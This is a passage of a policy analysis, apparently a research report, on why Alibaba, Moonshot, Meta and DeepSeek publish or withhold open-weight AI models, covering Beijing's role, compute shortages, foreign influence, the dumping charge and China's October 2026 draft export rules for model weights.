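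The company wanted $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which would require growth of more than 40% a year, and had pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years. Thorbecke saw closed models as a way to escape the price war among Chinese developers.

However, Alibaba did not charge the leaders' prices for its closed models. Qwen3.7-Max cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, less than Moonshot's open K3 at $3 and $15. Alibaba may have gained more from being the only seller. Customers can run an open Qwen model on Amazon's or Tencent's cloud, but they have to buy Qwen3.7-Max from Alibaba, which can then sell them storage, databases and office software.

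Alibaba can also profit from models that its competitors publish. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud platform offers Kimi K3 under a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba also owns shares in Moonshot. It can therefore keep selling computing for open-weight models without publishing its own best ones.

Alibaba's policy of keeping its largest models closed may be less settled than it looked in the spring. In July 2026, after almost a year of this policy, the company promised to publish the largest Qwen3.8. But the version it released in August was the same size as the models it had already been publishing.

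### Moonshot: open weights with a bill for large hosts

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations, according to Interconnected. Programmers outside China gradually found that Kimi models were good and cheap. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

Customers still wanted Moonshot's own service after it published K2.5. In early March 2026, a month after the release, the company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments and prepaid guarantees to secure computing capacity. By June recurring revenue was $300 million, and Rhodium later estimated it at $1 billion.

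Moonshot could not keep up with demand after launching K3, so it paused new subscriptions and reserved its computing capacity for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that these controls don't fully explain why Chinese companies publish their models, but that a shortage of computing capacity makes doing so more attractive.

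Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after the launch, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model and large numbers of agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). These additions made K3 easier to host, and Moonshot now wanted to charge the companies hosting it. Moonshot AI's K3 licence does not count companies as sellers of model access if their products use K3 only for particular features, so the fees apply mainly to cloud platforms.

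Smaller platforms were the first to agree to share revenue. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* describes Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in which the companies had not yet agreed on which revenue counts, how to audit the tokens sold, or what usage data Moonshot would receive. On 21 September, Amazon began offering K3 under a revenue-sharing arrangement based on customer usage.

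A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can afford to sell. If a host pays a fraction *r* of its revenue to the developer and spends *h* on running the model, its price *p* must satisfy

(1 − *r*) × *p* ≥ *h*, or *p* ≥ *h* / (1 − *r*).

Moonshot has reportedly sought a share of up to 30%, which at the top of that range would put the minimum price 43% above hosting cost. In the earlier email-sorting example, the minimum would rise from $0.50 to $0.71, and the most the leader could charge would rise from $0.80 to $1.01.

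Early prices suggest that competition among K3's hosts was weak. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at exactly Moonshot's price. By contrast, some hosts of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash soon undercut Zhipu. Wallstreetcn found the similar K3 prices surprising because the hosts have different chips and costs, but it knew of no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. K3 is also so large that few companies can run it, which would have limited competition even without a fee.

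The agreements also expose Moonshot to American law. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the US government stop companies from using weights they have simply downloaded. A contract with Moonshot is easier to restrict. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American cloud providers could no longer legally pay it for K3.

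Moonshot still published an even stronger model, K3.1 Pro. According to Willison, when it went on sale in October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). It did much worse on some other tests. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for a closed model, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement.

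Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit one ability by removing cybersecurity material from part of the model's training. The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the skill remained. A developer can still publish models near the frontier while trying to leave out particular skills.

Investors have paid for most of this. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and in May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile (China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026)). According to CFi.CN's *Moonshot因Kimi火爆暂停订阅 300亿估值冲刺香港IPO* (2026), it had raised over $5.5 billion in total by July, about 18 times its recurring revenue in June. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*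 (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was closing one round at a $31.5 billion valuation while arranging another at up to $50 billion.

Moonshot then filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion. It first had to unwind a corporate structure with an overseas holding company (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). It has also considered listing in Shanghai at the same time. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

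### Meta: an American follower changes course

Meta used open-weight release as a competitive tactic before any of the Chinese companies became well known for it, and did so without a state plan. It funded Llama with advertising revenue. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million, roughly 30 times what DeepSeek reported for R1's base model. Meta could afford to give the model away because it did not depend on selling access to models.

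Llama gave Meta a great deal of influence for a while, but it also helped create a supply of free models that Meta later lost control of. Some of the Chinese developers who had built on Llama later published better models, and Meta lost most of its share of downloads.

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark in its own apps and through an API but did not release the weights (Xu et al.). Four months later it published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer. Meta and Alibaba then had much the same policy of letting anyone download a small model while offering a stronger one only as a service.

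Meta's reasons for not publishing Muse Spark's weights are uncertain. Once Meta offered an API for the model, publishing the weights would have let other hosts compete with it. Chinese releases may also have made Meta's own less necessary. If Meta wanted cheap models to exist so that no rival could control the market, Moonshot and DeepSeek were now providing them at their own expense.

Meta closed Muse Spark while companies such as Moonshot still published their models. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro nevertheless overtook Meta's newer Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). In 2024, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B openly even though the model was close to the frontier. These decisions do not fit a simple rule that followers stop publishing when they catch up.

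The case shows that a company can have commercial reasons both to publish strong models and to stop, with no government behind either decision.

### How followers pay for the next model

Alibaba and Meta can fund new models with money from their large existing businesses, while DeepSeek and Moonshot depend on investors and earn little at home. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay for AI video but hardly at all for text models and general assistants, so Chinese developers get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. This gives them another reason to publish weights, which foreign companies can use without sending data to China.

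Graylin and colleagues report that China's central and local governments both want shares in AI startups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. DeepSeek and Moonshot have accepted some state investment anyway.

American officials say that Chinese developers can afford to compete because they saved much of the cost of research by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic complained about 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which it attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot, aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning in long tasks. In September three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to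 train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It quotes one American official who says that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. No court has ruled on the accusations, and the public figures do not show how much distillation improved any of the models. Distillation can make a model cheaper to develop, but it could explain only part of the low prices, because hosts' prices depend mainly on the cost of running the model.

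### Whether followers keep publishing near the frontier

The four companies responded differently as their models improved or their need for revenue grew. Moonshot came closest to the frontier and badly needed money, yet it kept publishing its weights and tried to collect fees from companies that hosted its models. Alibaba had far more money but closed its best models. Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that they faced no government pressure to close their models and considered Alibaba's change a business decision. They may not have felt free to say otherwise to foreign visitors.

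Computing capacity offers a better explanation of the differences.

| Company | Main business besides models | Capacity to serve customers | Strongest models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | Limited, with about 1 GW more planned | Open, permissive licence |
| Moonshot | None | Too little for demand at K3's launch | Open after 11–12 days, with terms for large hosts |
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing | China's leading cloud provider | Mostly closed, but a large open Qwen3.8 promised |
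| Meta | Advertising | Large data centres of its own | Muse Spark closed |

A company with plenty of data centres can serve every customer that an exclusive model attracts, but one short of chips has to turn some away. The company short of chips therefore loses less when others host its model, and it gains if it can charge them a fee. By this reasoning, Alibaba and Meta had more to gain from closing their best models than DeepSeek and Moonshot did.

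A company's complementary products seem to affect which models it publishes more than whether it publishes any. Habibi's finding that large technology companies were more open than other for-profit developers predates the model closures of 2025 and 2026. Alibaba and Meta still release the weights of their smaller models, which spread widely and may bring in customers for their other products. They charge for the larger models, which compete more directly with Claude and GPT.

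Four cases are enough to disprove a general rule. Moonshot shows that a follower can come close to the frontier and still publish, and Meta shows that a company can use the tactic without a state behind it. The four cases cannot show how common either behavior is, because all were chosen for their well-known open releases. Including ByteDance would make a closed strategy look more common. The companies also influence one another. Alibaba's promise to publish a large Qwen3.8 may have been a response to K3, and Meta may have found it easier to keep Muse Spark closed because Chinese companies were publishing so much.

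The computing-capacity explanation covers only four companies and was devised after the fact. DeepSeek and Moonshot will soon provide a better test, because both plan to list their shares and are trying to obtain many more chips. If limited capacity kept their models open, they should start to hold back their best models, or tighten their licences further, once they can serve most of their customers themselves.

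## Policy documents and expert readings: does open release serve the Chinese state?

Whether Beijing designed the open-weight strategy is a separate question from whether it benefits, because a government can benefit from something that companies began for their own reasons. Official documents and the order of events help answer the first question. The second depends on how a free model is supposed to help China, and on whether China could get the same help without publishing the weights worldwide.

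### Official statements on open source

The Chinese government endorsed open source in AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Its plan for AI development that year used the slogan 开源开放, "open source and openness", for sharing software, data and research. Officials still use the phrase loosely. In March 2026 Xinhua applied it to chip designs, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

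The State Council, China's cabinet, made more specific promises in its AI Plus plan of August 2025, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It described AI as an "international public good", promised to support open-source communities, and encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' degrees and staff evaluations. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which supports cross-border open-source communities. The *15th Five Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030, has two short lines on open source in its section on digital development. Xi Jinping discussed open source again in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026).

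| Text | On openness | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Global action plan, July 2025 | Cross-border open-source communities and an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology | Different rules for different categories and tiers of AI |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Support for communities and internationally influential open-source projects | Better security assessment and registration |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | A stronger open-source ecosystem at home and abroad | Tiered management and risk control over a system's whole life |
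| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | AI always under human control, with measures to "forestall loss of control" |

None of these passages on open source requires a company to publish its weights. The word "non-sensitive" in the global action plan also leaves the government free to decide later that a powerful model is too sensitive to share.

Many journalists took Xi's speech as a commitment to open models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described it as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing such models. Webster disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The second of Xi's four points was a demand for security and control. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks they have not yet decided how to balance the two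 for open weights.

A statement by the chair of the governance meeting held alongside the conference supports Webster's reading. The chair praised open source but asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist concludes that a company may keep its models closed if it needs the money.

### Whether Beijing designed the strategy

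Companies seem to have moved before the state did. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that DeepSeek had been publishing models for some time before Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, which he did only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Zhipu's flagship model was still closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed management's mind, and that Zhipu had to be open to reach American customers at all because they would not accept an API from a Chinese company.

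Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described the commercial logic of open release before his company adopted it. In a March 2024 interview, he said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". By August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, he described open weights as a way to find more customers. A startup could build a legal assistant on K2, for example, though the startup's work would not improve the base model.

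Chinese companies began releasing open models, and the government then encouraged them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. It links state support to a rise in the number of Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. That link is weakened by the larger American increase over the same period, from 213 to 622, which happened without a comparable national policy. Meinhardt and colleagues still judge that state support played a substantial role in the Chinese models' success, though it was not the only cause.

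Beijing can also influence releases simply by allowing or forbidding them. Webster argues that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable. Each release was therefore a government decision in the weak sense that officials allowed it.

Alibaba's promise to publish the largest Qwen3.8 model may be a sign of stronger state pressure. The company made the promise two days after Xi's speech, and The Strategist attributes it to the speech, but it could equally have been a response to K3.

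### A strategy or a shortage of chips

Perhaps neither Beijing nor the companies would have chosen open weights if China had more chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing capacity and was two years behind as a result. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let others run its models. Cheung and Wang consider official support for open weights a calculated response to this shortage.

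The chip shortage affects training and serving differently. To train a model, a company needs a large pool of chips for some weeks or months, and can then use them for something else. To serve customers, it needs chips for as long as people use the model, and twice the traffic takes about twice the chips. Under American export controls, a Chinese company could therefore train one excellent model but lack the chips to meet demand for it.

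*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from India's Takshashila Institution, rejects chip scarcity as the main explanation. It cites reports of idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers and points out that older chips can run models adequately. It also argues that if scarcity drove openness, the companies with the fewest chips would publish the most. But Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, has published more than anyone, and Meta published Llama when it had no trouble buying chips.

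Idle chips help a developer only if they suit its model and it can rent them at a reasonable price. Luong mentions that data centres in some regions with subsidized electricity were 20 to 30% full, yet Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions when K3 came out. Alibaba has published many models but kept most of its strongest recent ones closed. Companies can also have other reasons to publish, as Meta did, though compute scarcity may still matter for Moonshot.

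Luong leaves open whether the Chinese approach reflects preference or necessity. It could easily be both, since a government that turned to open models because of a shortage may keep supporting them after the shortage ends.

### Five explanations

Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for the Chinese releases, which can all be true at once.

| Explanation | How it works | Main weakness |
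|---|---|---|
| Low training costs | Distillation and efficient design make a model cheap enough to give away | A cheap model can still earn money if it stays closed |
| Prestige | Free models prove that China can compete and that other countries have an alternative to American suppliers | DeepSeek published its models before it had official attention |
| Undermining rivals | Free models reduce what American developers can charge | A company does not collect what its rivals lose |
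| Ability to absorb costs | Cheap, state-directed capital produces too many developers, and competition pushes prices towards zero | The largest sums cited went to chips |
| Infrastructure | More use of AI raises demand for cloud services, hardware and energy equipment from China | Users can run the models on American chips and clouds |

The first explanation depends on low costs, while the fourth depends on China's ability to bear high ones. Kotasthane and colleagues think both are partly right. Chinese developers spend much less than American ones, but training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 still costs an estimated $200 million. Provincial governments pay 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training some models.

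The solar industry is a precedent for the fourth explanation. Chinese banks lend at low rates because capital controls keep household savings in the country. Companies rushed into solar, built too many factories and sold panels at prices that foreign competitors could not match. By early 2026, Chinese developers had registered 820 language models with the government. In such a crowded market, a developer may publish its weights simply to get noticed, without any official planning it.

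Kotasthane and colleagues expect the strategy to last because it has several reasons behind it and could survive losing some of them. But officials and companies have different reasons. Officials may care about prestige and about harming American companies, while Alibaba cares about cloud sales. Moonshot earns nothing when a data centre in Kenya buys Chinese solar panels, so solar exports give it no reason to keep releasing its weights.

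The paper predicted that China would gradually begin restricting releases around late 2028. Draft controls appeared in October 2026.

### Two feedback loops

Luong makes the most detailed case that China benefits, based on two feedback loops.

The first is digital. A developer publishes a model, others adapt it, and the best adaptations help everyone build the next model. For instance, a small video-captioning model that ByteDance trained from one of Alibaba's Qwen models became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Laboratories that can study one another's work also avoid paying to repeat the same failed experiments. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this to a study group.

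The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models make AI worth using in more places. For example, a camera that inspects parts on a production line takes pictures of defects that nobody could collect from the web. A developer can use those pictures to train a better inspection model, which more factories will then want. The models can be small, so American controls on advanced chips do little to slow this loop. China has an unmatched manufacturing base, so Luong expects its advantage to grow.

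Luong gives an example from Guangdong, where AI using factory cameras cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year, about $140,000. In robotics, the Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control model from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. These cases show that AI can help a factory and that Qwen is useful to robot researchers. Neither shows the full loop, in which using an open model produces new industrial data, that data leads to a better model, and other factories adopt it.

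The data could also fail to reach model developers. Running a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so Alibaba learns about defects in a Guangdong factory only if the factory shares its records. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in April 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has created a national data agency and lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts. That may encourage them to collect data, but it also gives them a reason to charge for it.

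China still trailed the United States in AI use when Luong wrote. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China and 28.3% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025, though its data on China were weaker. The State Council wants over 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The government's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, in a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, promises 1,000 model enterprises and a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

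Open weights make these goals easier to reach because a small factory can adapt Qwen without negotiating a contract, but a foreign factory can do the same. China gains an advantage only if it uses the models more widely or learns more from using them than other countries do, and so far Luong's evidence for that is mainly the size of China's industry.

The Chinese state is itself a large user of DeepSeek's models. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of them, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Cheung and Wang argue that the government, banks and armed forces need the weights to run models offline on secret data without fear that a supplier will cut them off. The state could get this benefit without a public release, because DeepSeek could give the weights to a ministry under contract and keep them from everyone else.

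### Demand for Chinese chips and cloud services

Nvidia's chips dominate AI partly because of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on them. Makers of rival chips need their own software and popular models to write it for. Published weights give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers such models. Liang told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

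DeepSeek has deliberately helped Chinese chipmakers. In August 2025 it released a model in a data format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its new model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running the same day, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). They could hardly have done so without seeing the model in advance, so private cooperation might have provided this benefit too. With a public release, programmers elsewhere also help make the model run better on Chinese hardware.

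The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders have also pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware. The laboratories still want American chips. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Greater demand for AI will not help Chinese chipmakers much until they can make more chips. A company in Brazil that wants to run Kimi K3 can rent Nvidia chips from Amazon, and Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. For now, some of the extra demand that Chinese models create goes to Nvidia.

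Chinese cloud companies can also benefit from open release, as Alibaba hopes to with Qwen. But they gain only when customers choose their services, and the tax revenue and influence that Beijing might gain also depend on customers choosing them.

### Influence abroad, and the comparison with Huawei

Governments that cannot build their own frontier models worry about depending on American companies, which can raise prices or withdraw service. Xi offered them an alternative in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government published an action plan the same day that invites other countries to build open-source communities together.

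Some Chinese scholars expect the adoption of Chinese models to give China influence over rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries using these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also says that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organizations were not particularly successful, and that she will wait for a broader range of members before judging China's current attempt.

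Sharma compares the releases with the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building telephone and internet networks abroad. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. No Western lender would match the offer, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition, and only years later did it regain some bargaining power by splitting the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. In the United States, the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural networks reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished.

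A downloaded model, unlike a telephone network, needs nothing further from its supplier. Sharma accepts that the comparison with telephone networks fails for the weights themselves, but thinks it works for everything else a country may buy with them. One can judge a country's dependence more clearly by asking what would happen if a Chinese supplier withdrew.

| What the country uses | If the supplier withdraws |
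|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The model keeps running |
| The developer's API | Service stops, but another host can offer the same model |
| A Chinese cloud | The country has to move its data and software |
| Chinese chips | Existing chips still work, but new ones and repairs may be hard to get |
| The next model | The country keeps the old model or changes to another family |

In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. In Egypt, Huawei opened a group of data centres and launched an Arabic language model alongside them. Huawei has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, many of whom will presumably learn to use its products.

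Other countries are deliberately avoiding dependence. South-East Asian developers have built their regional models on both American and Chinese ones, and many African projects use American clouds. Sharma calls today's dependence shallow, because a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter is free to leave. She would worry if developers stopped mixing models, or if their adapted versions and trained staff became tied to one Chinese model family.

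The last row of the table describes what is probably China's most durable source of influence. Countries come back for each new model, and Beijing could give its friends faster or easier access. But this works only while China has the best open-weight models and limits access to some of them. If it restricts too much, an American or European developer can take its place.

### Political bias in released models

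Chinese models could also spread the government's views. To offer a model in China, a developer has to comply with content rules, which affect how it chooses training data and trains the model to answer. Some of the effects remain in the published weights. If people abroad ask the model about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it may refuse to answer or give the official account.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that several investigations found this censorship fairly easy to remove from open models, and that many business users don't mind it. A bank that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never see a political answer. Refusals are also easier to fix than gaps in the training data. A user notices a refusal and can retrain the model to answer, but may not notice that the data left out one side of an argument.

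The greatest influence on opinion would probably come through apps, because people use them to ask about news and history. A user of DeepSeek's own app cannot retrain the model behind it. But Chinese apps had a small audience outside China in 2025. In a RAND study that Luong cites, American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models that year. In December 2025, ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million.

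The bias could spread further if developers build popular local products on the weights without checking for it. Singapore's national model, based on Qwen, will reach people who never chose a Chinese model. But its developers can test and correct it, which they could not do with a closed model from any country. Tests of a model's answers also cannot show whether those answers changed readers' minds. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese rules leave traces in models used abroad, but gives little reason to think that Beijing gains much influence over opinion this way.

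### Weaker American laboratories and the dumping charge

Some American writers think the main purpose of the releases is to harm companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Burns, executive director of the Irregular Warfare Initiative, likens the releases to dumping in the Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*. He argues that American laboratories rely on investors who expect profits, while subsidies free Chinese laboratories from the need to earn a return. In his view, if free models destroy those profits, investors will stop funding American research and China can overtake the United States.

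Burns answers the objection that new technologies always become cheaper by arguing that timing matters. If profits collapsed in 2032, after the American companies had recovered their investment, that would be a normal sign of a maturing industry. A collapse now would come after investors had committed trillions of dollars to data centres.

In trade law, dumping usually means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home or less than it costs to produce. Releasing open weights doesn't meet the first definition, because Chinese and American companies can download Qwen on the same terms. Whether it meets the second depends on whether the cost includes training the model, which may have cost $200 million, or only making another copy, which costs almost nothing. If development costs count, every free program would be dumping, including Meta's Llama.

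The evidence on subsidies is mixed. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, China has supported open-weight developers mostly through measures such as educating engineers and building computing centres, rather than by paying them directly. But some local governments do fund open-source AI projects, and Luong reports that Beijing subsidizes customers' use of models. Burns emphasizes offers from three provinces and regions to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half.

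Cheap electricity cannot explain most of the price gap between open Chinese models and the top American ones. If power makes up a tenth of the cost of running a model, halving the power bill would lower the total cost by 5%, whereas open Chinese models have often sold for 60 to 90% less. An American host that runs GLM-5.2 in Texas pays Texan electricity prices and receives no subsidy from Gansu. Subsidies could matter more for training, since they may allow a developer to keep releasing models that do not recover their costs.

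A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors normally plans to raise prices once they are gone. Open weights make that difficult because customers can keep using the old model and other hosts can keep selling access to it. A government that only wanted to slow American research might not care about recovering the money. But there is little sign of such a slowdown. The leading American laboratories' revenue has grown several-fold since 2025, and they still have far more money for research than Chinese laboratories do.

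The releases may even have strengthened American competition. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and the White House made open models part of its AI strategy in July 2025. The following month, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in more than five years.

### What openness costs China

The most visible cost of open release is forgone revenue. Other companies host DeepSeek's models and collect most of what customers spend on them. China as a whole loses less than DeepSeek, because some of these hosts are Chinese, but it earns nothing when Amazon or Microsoft sells access to a model unless the developer has negotiated a fee. Technicians told The Strategist in May 2026 that Moonshot's researchers preferred open models while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Alibaba had a similar dispute before it closed some of its best models.

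American companies such as Cursor also use the models to improve their own products. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen because it is cheap and good enough. The leaders can study Chinese methods as well. DeepSeek showed how to use mixture of experts, an existing design, in very large open models, and the design is now standard at the frontier.

Meta has already lost out by releasing its models openly, and it reportedly moved towards closed models partly because Chinese developers had learned from Llama. If Chinese models became the best in the world, American laboratories could learn from them in the same way, and they have more chips than Chinese developers to make use of what they learned.

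Once the weights are public, Beijing cannot stop a hostile government or a criminal from using them against China. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that this risk was small because few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. The United States has the hardware, he or she said, but it already has stronger models. By that reasoning, the risk grows as Chinese models approach the frontier and as hardware gets cheaper. In July 2026, the month K3 came out, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

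## China's 2026 export rules for model weights

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding the strongest AI models to a list of technologies that companies may not freely export. The list, kept by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, prohibits the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. The ministries added battery-making technologies in July 2025. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets that addition as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. Chinese companies are still followers in AI, so protecting a lead is a less obvious motive for the 2026 proposal.

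### From private talks to a draft list

Officials began work on the AI controls in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Reuters reported the discussions on 7 July. The commerce ministry led them, and participants included the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the limits could have covered closed models as well as open-weight ones. Officials also discussed restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making leaks of model technology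 an offence under the National Security Law.

The United States had just set an example on 12 June, when its Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. Chinese officials also had reason to worry about their own companies' releases, because Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, was, according to RANE, almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws.

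The talks did not stop the release of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced nine days after the Reuters report. On 21 July, before the weights were public, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily praised it as the world's largest open-source model. Cheung and Wang note that Moonshot then uploaded the weights a day ahead of schedule. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

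The two ministries published their proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (2026). It lists 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The draft does not cover use through an API, so officials appear to have dropped the idea of limiting foreigners' access to closed models.

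### What is in force and what is only proposed

The announcement contains a proposed list of bans and licence requirements, open for public comment until 15 November, and a duty that applied immediately. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which examines the draft entry by entry, found no final list as of 28 October, and the ministries seem not to have issued one by early December. Until they do, no Chinese company needs a licence under the new entries.

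The duty is registration. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register the export first on the commerce ministry's website, and this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect. It applies when a company

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
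- receives a notice from the ministry that some other kind of export needs registering.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. They report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These requirements suit a contract with one foreign buyer better than a free download, which has no price and no known recipients.

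On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The two companies had told the ministry what they were exporting, and the process had taken less than a week. Some English-language accounts described the registrations as approval. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), for example, asks what China's "new approval" changes for DeepSeek, whose models people abroad were already using.

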